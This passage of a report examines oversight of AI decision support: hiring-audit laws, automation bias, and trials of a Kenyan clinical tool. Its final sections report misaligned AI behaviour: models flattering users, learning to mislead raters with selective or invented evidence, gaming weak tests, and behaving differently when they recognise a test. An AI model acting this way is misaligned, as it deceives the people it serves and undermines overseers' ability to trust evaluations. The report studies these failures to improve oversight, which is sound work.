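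The impact ratio is demographic parity expressed as a ratio, so it does not show whether the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. An employer could raise the ratio in the example to 1 by inviting a fourth woman at random, without improving how accurately the tool assesses candidates.

Many decision support tools may also fall outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight therefore needs no audit. Yet biased advice can affect decisions even when people often don't follow it, as in the hiring and lending experiment described earlier.

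### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

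The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An inspector who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law or uses no tool the law covers. Applicants often cannot help, because they do not know software screened them. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting.

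### Colorado and clinical software

In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law covering AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, health care and other services. It required deployers of high-risk systems to carry out annual impact assessments. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, to leave time to rewrite it during the 2026 session. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to an organisation's current duties.

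US law excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device, as described at the start. The exclusion does not require anyone to measure accuracy in live use, compare groups of patients or count overrides, and the FDA's 2026 guidance on it is not binding.

Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exclusion, so a tool that looks for bleeding on CT scans is still a device. Software that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's written history might qualify, even though a wrong suggestion could do serious harm. Regulators may not have checked the accuracy of such a tool before a hospital buys it.

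### Dividing the work of oversight

A law can require human oversight without specifying who should notice which problem. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual pieces of advice before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

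In one hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0% to 100% for fit. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

| Layer | Person | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Warnings about audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
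| Systemic | Technician | A dashboard of benchmarks and fairness metrics, with alarms | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reports from the other two, with no display listed | Decide whether a problem is a fairness issue, stop the scoring, propose a repair |

The division suits the information each person has. A hiring manager can hear that a recording is poor but cannot see a gap that appears only across hundreds of applicants. The technician can see that gap but may not know whether it is unlawful.

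The example also has weaknesses. The compliance officer depends on colleagues to report problems, so a fault that neither colleague reports would not reach the officer. The hiring manager is responsible for filling jobs quickly, which discourages careful checks. Measuring a transcription error rate normally requires a correct transcript for comparison. The manager would not have one for a new interview, so the warning tool would have to estimate the rate.

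When the researchers filled in their template for this case, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They also applied the template to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The framework's own creators did these exercises on paper, so the results show that the template can expose unclear responsibilities, but not that it reduces harm.

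### Proving automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a risk that providers will treat this as a duty only to include a warning in the instructions. They argue that the measures must be effective because the article requires effective oversight. But deployers control many causes of automation bias, such as workload and time pressure, and the article on deployers does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly share the duty for the causes they control.

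The duty would be difficult to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator would probably look for automation bias itself as evidence that the measures had failed. One bad decision rarely establishes bias, because a person can make the same mistake without deferring to the machine. The regulator would usually need many decisions, and re-enacting them in an experiment would be slow and expensive.

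The regulator would also have to show that the overseer should have decided differently. Suppose the provider of the hiring tool treats an impact ratio below 0.80 as a sign of unfairness. An overseer sees the ratio of 0.75, considers the applicants and concludes that the selection was fair. By the provider's standard, the overseer has wrongly accepted the tool's output. But EU discrimination law depends heavily on context and does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold, so the decision may still be reasonable. The problem is worse in court cases, because a judge's decision can be tested only through another legal procedure.

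Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. An expert could check what overseers had learned about automation bias, or use time stamps to see whether they approved cases too quickly to have read them.

Measuring how much the advice influences overseers, as described earlier, would give stronger evidence even when nobody agrees on the right answer. But it would not show whether overseers relied on the advice too much, because good advice should also change people's minds.

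A strict duty could also make overseers too distrustful of AI advice. Laux and Ruschemeier note that providers might design systems to encourage people to reject advice, since the law mentions overreliance but not excessive distrust. Deployers would then bear the consequences of the extra mistakes, and applicants could lose opportunities that sound advice would have given them.

### Protection or paperwork

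Supporters of mandatory metrics can point out that few AI healthcare tools have a plan for monitoring after deployment. A mandatory metric gives outsiders a figure to question and stops an organisation from choosing its measure after seeing the results. It can also help an employee who wants to stop a harmful tool, because a manager can dismiss a personal concern more easily than a breached limit.

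The case against these legal duties is that organisations can produce the required documents without making anyone safer. In New York, employers could skip the audit with little risk that the city would notice, and those that complied could publish a poor ratio without changing anything. Compliance also takes money and staff time that could go to reviewing cases. The European Union cited a heavier-than-expected burden when it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

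The Comptroller's audit is evidence of weak enforcement, so it cannot show what mandatory metrics would achieve if the city enforced them. Measuring that effect would require comparing hiring outcomes before and after employers began their audits, or between similar employers covered and not covered by the law. A required metric is more likely to protect people when a bad result also triggers a required response. New York requires a metric but no response to a bad result. The EU will require deployers to suspend a system they have reason to consider dangerous, but it sets no numerical threshold for doing so.

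## One clinical tool measured by raters, a dashboard and a randomized trial

AI Consult is a decision support tool that checks the work of clinicians at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Researchers have assessed it with human raters, model graders, a dashboard and a randomised trial, and the results are not all consistent. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often has no senior colleague to ask.

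When a clinical officer finishes part of a patient's electronic record, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a summary of local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green means no concerns, and yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert pops up and must be acknowledged, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinician who had prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The tool gave a red alert because no test had found a parasite, and the clinician removed the prescription.

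### What 108 physicians found

From late January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The physicians did not know which group a visit belonged to, or that the study concerned an AI tool.

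The physicians scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 meant the clinician had made an error (for example, prescribing an antibiotic for no documented reason). The main results cover seven weeks, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures imply that physicians found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 50% of visits with it and 57% without it.

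These ratings were noisy. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement beyond chance (kappa) on whether an error was present was only 0.22 to 0.29. Random mistakes shrink a difference between groups but don't remove it, so it can still show up. In an invented example, each physician reports an error in 75% of the visits that have one and in 25% of those that don't.

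| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a real error | 50% | 40% |
| Visits with a correctly reported error | 37.5% | 30% |
| Visits with a wrongly reported error | 12.5% | 15% |
| All visits with a reported error | 50% | 45% |

Without the tool, two such physicians would agree on 62.5% of visits, for a kappa of 0.25. The measured gap is the real gap multiplied by the difference between the two reporting rates, which gives 10 points × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5 points. With 100 visits in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from −9 to 19 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 1,500 visits in each group, it would run from about 1 to 9 points.

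This works only if physician raters make the same mistakes equally often in both groups, and AI Consult may have changed that by changing the notes. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Suppose half the visits in both groups had a real error, but fuller notes led raters to wrongly report errors in 20% of the other visits instead of 25%. The percentage of visits with a reported error would then be 2.5 points lower with the tool, even though care was identical.

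Some of the clearest improvements were in what clinicians wrote down. Relevant examination findings were missing from 34% of records with the tool and 45% without it. The main diagnosis was probably wrong in 23% of records with the tool and 27% without it, a smaller difference but harder to attribute to fuller notes. Clinicians in both groups missed relevant additional diagnoses equally often (27%), although in one of the paper's examples AI Consult caught a missed anaemia.

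### The same visits, graded by language models

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the records using the physicians' instructions. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, o3's showed 19.1% fewer, and the physicians' showed 12.7% fewer. The reductions in diagnostic errors were closer, at 19.4% for GPT-4.1, 16.4% for o3 and 16.0% for the physicians.

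One possible explanation is that the models made fewer random mistakes, which make the measured gap smaller than the real one. The models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. On errors in history-taking, for example, kappa was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3, compared with 0.26 between two physicians.

Korom and colleagues suggest a less favorable explanation. Clinicians with the tool had been revising their records in response to GPT-4o, so the records may have been better suited to scoring well with a related model than to meeting patients' needs. Both explanations could be true. GPT-4.1's estimate for treatment also shrank after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics.

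### The "left in red" rate

Penda's managers condensed more than 8,000 model responses a day into one dashboard figure, the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the tool's last response in any category was red. If a clinician changes a decision after a red alert, the tool checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green. Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, which gave the managers a comparison.

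At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were having little effect. Staff who watched clinicians work found that responses often came too slowly to be useful, and engineers sped up the software. Penda also coached clinicians and told each one their rate and how it ranked among colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

The physicians' ratings show how well the tool's colours matched errors:

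| Tool's last response | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about tests. Even when the tool ended on green for treatment, physicians found a treatment error in a third of visits. The "left in red" rate also overstates the improvement. It was half as high with the tool, but the treatment errors physicians found were only 13% less common.

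Ranking clinicians on this rate is risky because the tool produces it, and a metric used as a target can stop measuring what it was meant to. A clinician can lower the rate by improving care, by rewording the record or by accepting bad advice. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient vomited up all medication. The clinician would serve the patient best by leaving that alert red, but doing so would hurt the clinician's ranking.

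The rate can also change even if clinicians provide the same care. During development, Penda relaxed the threshold for incomplete histories because it was producing too many red alerts. A similar adjustment now would improve every clinician's rate.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first response in any category was red also fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, though they may also have learned what to enter to avoid red alerts. The comparison of colours with errors combined both groups, so it cannot show whether the colours became less informative among clinicians who knew their ranking. Physicians could test this by regularly rating a random sample of those clinicians' visits.

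### Whether patients recovered

Korom and colleagues also used Penda's routine phone calls to patients eight days after a visit. In the group with AI Consult, 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, which could easily be chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%).

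Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a randomised trial at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family medicine specialists, who also did not know the group, then decided whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. A treatment failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

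Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool prevented failures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, mentions the 23% decrease but not the higher raw number of failures with the tool.

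Raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the group with the tool and 401 in the other. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
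| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.88%) |

The total is worse with the tool only because more of the patients in the tool group went to clinic A, where failures are common. Adjustment compares patients within each clinic. It also limits the influence of any one clinician with unusually many failures, which matters because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients.

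The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model. Readers cannot check the explanation because the paper does not list failures by clinic and group. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

The panel's ratings of 2,000 visits gave a much clearer result. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). The paper says the panel did not know the group assignments when judging treatment failures, but does not say whether this was also true for these ratings.

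### Safe alerts, seldom followed in full

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

Partial compliance may explain why the "left in red" rate was low even though clinicians fully followed so few alerts. A small change to the record may be enough to turn the tool's response yellow. The 91.8% figure covers only alerts the tool raised, not problems it missed.

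A review of an earlier version of the tool found more harmful advice. Before 2025, clinicians had to click a button to consult it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians examined 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of those made it at least partly into the final record. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

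Penda's own audit of that version had found no unsafe advice in 99 assessable cases. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 3,000, so Penda's staff must have applied a different standard or looked at unusually safe cases. The stricter standard was partly subjective, as one physician accounted for 10 of the 37 concerns rated major.

The same review found that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This gap may overstate how readily clinicians followed bad advice, because many of the major concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who ignored the tool and kept that treatment could count as having followed harmful advice. *From model failure to system harm* cites the review and the trial as reasons to measure a model's output, clinicians'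 use of it and patients' outcomes separately.

### Three ways to read the trial

Treatment failures may have been too rare for the trial to detect a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 23% reduction would take about 40,000 patients, by the usual sample-size formula with the trial's own allowance for differences between clinicians. The actual trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

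The real effect could well be smaller than 23%. If every failure resulted from a treatment error, and failures fell by the same 13% as rated treatment errors in the earlier study, a trial would need about 130,000 patients to detect the difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, gives a similar figure of 139,000 in Michigan Public's report.

The comparison group may also have improved. Clinicians at all 16 clinics could use the earlier version in 2024, and the trial began four days after Korom's study ended. Any habits they had kept from using the tool would have narrowed the difference between the groups. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the clearest results in Korom's study came after Penda began coaching and ranking clinicians. In the month before Penda began doing so, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could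 have been due to chance.

A second possible interpretation is that AI Consult improved clinicians' notes more than their care of patients. Physicians in both studies judged written records, and the software lets clinicians copy its suggestions into those records. Counts of specific actions in the trial showed no clear improvement in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small; the one on antibiotics for fever included only 315 patients.

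But some care certainly changed, as with the child who no longer received metronidazole. Michigan Public describes another case, in which a clinical officer took a four-month-old's fever and stuffy nose for a cold. After a yellow alert about the baby's fast heart rate, the officer listened to the heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. In the trial, average spending on antibiotics was also 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

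The third reading is that any benefit is too small to matter. The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with a central estimate of five fewer. Even preventing five would justify the cost of the language model, which is 4 cents per patient, or $8 per failure prevented. Software and staff would add to this. Clinicians' time could be the larger cost, because the median visit in Korom's study took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, however, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

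The third reading is the least convincing because the cost is low. The evidence is consistent with a modest improvement in clinicians' decisions that better notes made look larger. It does not establish that more patients recovered, and it is too limited to rule out rare harm. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the study shows AI can be integrated safely into clinical work. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool, but a harm that affected one patient in 10,000 would probably not have appeared in the trial.

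### Who ran the studies, and which patients they compared

OpenAI had a commercial interest in Korom's results. It funded the study, selected the 108 physicians, took part in the analysis and supplied the models used as graders. Blinding and random sampling made it harder to favour the tool in individual ratings, but OpenAI still helped decide what to measure and how to present the results. The analysis code is public, but the patient data are not.

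The trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and Agweyu and colleagues state that OpenAI had no role in its design, analysis or publication. But OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. The trial's higher ratings for diagnosis and treatment therefore support Korom's findings, but do not settle whether physicians were rewarding better notes.

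Neither study tested whether AI Consult helped men and women equally, or richer and poorer patients. Korom and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients paid through insurance or in cash. Adjustment keeps these differences from distorting the average effect, but does not show whether the effect was the same in each group. The trial compared children with adults, selected conditions with others, and visits at different times. It found no clear differences, but with only 196 failures, it could have missed large ones. It also excluded patients whom researchers could not contact afterwards, who may have included some of the poorest.

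Neither study reported whether clinicians followed alerts equally often for different groups of patients. Rated errors are far more common than treatment failures, so the existing ratings could reveal at least a large difference in how much the tool helps each group. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to deposit de-identified records and ratings from the trial by June 2027, which may let other researchers look for such a difference.

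## Misalignment that ratings and metrics miss

Physicians in the Kenyan trial rated decisions made with AI Consult more highly, but the trial did not show that more patients recovered. People can approve of advice, or a metric can improve, without the advice serving its purpose, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not expose the problem.

### Advice that pleases people

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the facts do not justify it. A model that would suggest a blood test in reply to a neutral question may instead agree with a doctor who writes "this is just a virus, isn't it?"

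On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

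OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which score answers so that high-scoring ones become more common. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's update did well on most of the fixed tests, including those of behaviour. A small group of users also seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it, and it relied on the users' responses despite the testers' concern. A larger user trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

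Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. The account of the update comes from OpenAI, and readers cannot tell from it how much the clicks contributed, because the update combined several changes.

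Estimates of how common sycophancy is depend on the definition. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some researchers count only agreement with false claims, while others also count a failure to question how the user describes a situation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which models behaved sycophantically on 58.2% of medical and mathematical queries, but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in only 14.7%. On personal advice, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did.

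In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, that differed only in their instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and the default had no special instructions.

| | Accuracy first | Default | Agreeable | Very agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
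| Right answers to neutral questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Right answers after a user repeatedly objects | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Kinder feedback on work the user claims to like (ties excluded) | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |

An ordinary knowledge test would have shown no difference between these versions. In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version scored 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the others for respect and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. A dashboard that ranked the versions by satisfaction would have put the most accurate one last.

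This does not mean that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions were matters of opinion. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed with them. The two agreeable versions got no better ratings than the default.

Preference was also a poor guide in an experiment on decision support. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI's advice came with explanations that either listed the ingredients it had recognised or showed similar meals. Participants trusted and preferred the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals.

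### Errors that raters cannot see

Raters who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make this problem worse. RLHF rewards a model for answers that people, or a model imitating people, would rate highly.

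Raters in one study had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a story correctly. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so hardly anyone could have read one properly in that time. Training raised approval by 6 to 9 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers before training and 65% to 70% afterwards. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

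Later work has weakened this finding. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories short during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the story at all. Training could therefore teach the model little except how to sound right.

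When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human raters. They accept that rewarding approval can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that the 2024 experiment gives little evidence of how strong that incentive is in normal training.

The faulty set-up still resembles a mistake that a hospital could make. If raters see only a model's answer and a short summary of the case, they cannot reward the model for noticing something that appears only in the full record. A team that trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding it for plausible answers, much as the experiment did.

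AI can help raters check more than they could alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people judged 71.3% correctly and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as raters gained experience.

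A larger study found that AI assistance can make raters worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as recognising deception and unsafe plans. When the AI was wrong, panels of three raters were right about 36% of the time without AI assistance and about 21% of the time with it.

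One form of assistance, which used Gemini, raised the raters' overall accuracy by 2 points. They gained 11.5 points on the 63% of questions that Gemini answered correctly and lost 14.4 points on the other 37%. Anyone tracking only overall accuracy would have recorded an improvement, although the raters had become less useful as a check on the AI. Shi and colleagues treat the comparisons as observational, so the assistance may not explain all of the 14.4-point loss. Their raters came from an online platform, and specialists might be better at resisting wrong suggestions.

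### When a metric becomes a target

A metric can track what it is meant to measure well until someone tries to optimize it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, it is easy to raise a decision support tool's acceptance rate without improving the decisions it supports.

Suppose a tool gives doctors 1,000 pieces of advice a month. Most of the advice confirms what the doctor already planned, and doctors always accept it. The rest proposes changes, and we assume for simplicity that every change doctors accept corrects an error. Managers then ask the tool's developers for an acceptance rate of at least 90%, so the developers suppress the proposals doctors are most likely to reject.

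| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that confirms the doctor's plan | 700 | 900 |
| Advice that proposes a change | 300 | 100 |
| Proposed changes that doctors accept | 100 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 95% |
| Errors corrected | 100 | 50 |

The acceptance rate rises by 15 points while the tool corrects half as many errors. Developers can cause this unintentionally if they train the model on acceptance, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up clicks, because agreeing with doctors is the easiest way to get suggestions accepted. The hospital could also raise the rate by requiring a typed reason for every override, which would change what doctors click without necessarily changing what they do. Penda's "left in red" rate became open to similar gaming once managers ranked clinicians on it.

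Wen and colleagues trained a model to write computer programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because human raters tended to write simple tests too. Rater approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were correct hardly more often. Some passed every test the raters wrote and still contained errors. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the software cut off about a third of the programming problems during training.

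Acceptance rates and user ratings still have some value. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. These metrics are safer as prompts for investigation than as targets, and a hospital that sets a target should also keep a separate measure that nobody is rewarded for. In the example, clinicians could review a random sample of cases each month and count the errors that the tool corrected or missed.

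### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can tell that they are being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model said it was being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. It generally behaved unusually well after noticing a test.

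Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent a scenario as fake or suspicious. In some cases, this increased bad behaviour, so the original tests had probably made the model look somewhat better than it was. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspects an innocent explanation, that noticing a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more prominent.

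Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real sessions.

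Developers do not know how often this happens. Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI says test awareness has already influenced some alignment test results. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

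The wording of a prompt alone can change how a model behaves. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes a study that gave ten models a rule to follow in everyday dilemmas. Telling a model that its answers might be monitored, rather than that they would not be, changed how often it followed the rule by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. An organisation should therefore test a tool with the exact instructions it will have in live use.

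There is less evidence that models' ability to recognise tests distorts the results for ordinary decision support. Most of the research concerns coding, invented dilemmas or artificial scenarios in which a model acts on its own. In a 2025 study covered by The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, models were worse at recognising tests in plain conversations, where the best scored 0.71 to 0.77 and chance was 0.5. They also mistook too many real interactions for tests, so a model might behave with a real patient as it would in a test.

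The hiring and lending audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, described earlier, is closer to decision support. The models it tested usually recognised the bias test, but they ranked near-identical applicants equally, which was also the right answer, so recognising the test may have made no difference. Running a tool silently on live cases avoids most of the problem of models recognising tests, because the model gets the same input as in normal use.

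### Simpler design errors

Many faults in decision support do not involve flattery or test detection. A conventional risk score gives the same output for the same inputs whether or not anyone is testing it, and its developers normally train it on recorded outcomes rather than approval. The care-management algorithm and the late-warning sepsis models described earlier can be fixed with better labels, without a theory of how the models behave.

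Raters' limits and badly chosen targets can affect any tool, including a conventional risk score.

Language models also fail for simple reasons, such as a missing allergy in the input or an outdated guideline in the instructions. When AI Consult endorsed a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes, it may have been deferring to the clinician or unable to identify the right treatment. Penda could test this by deleting the treatment from the notes and rerunning the model. If the model then recommended the right treatment in most such cases, deference would be the more likely explanation.

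### Tests with known answers

An organisation can run this check more systematically by taking cases with established answers and giving the model three versions of each, one with no opinion from the doctor, one with a correct opinion and one with a wrong opinion.

In this invented example, the model is right in 90% of cases when the doctor gives no opinion. When doctors do give one, they are right in 90% of cases.

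| | Share of cases | Model right without an opinion | Model right with the doctor's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor is right | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Doctor is wrong | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| All cases | 100% | 90% | 93% |

Overall accuracy improves because the model copies doctors who are usually right. But it now catches only half of their mistakes, down from 90%, and catching mistakes is the main reason to have the tool. An accuracy chart would show the improvement but not this drop.

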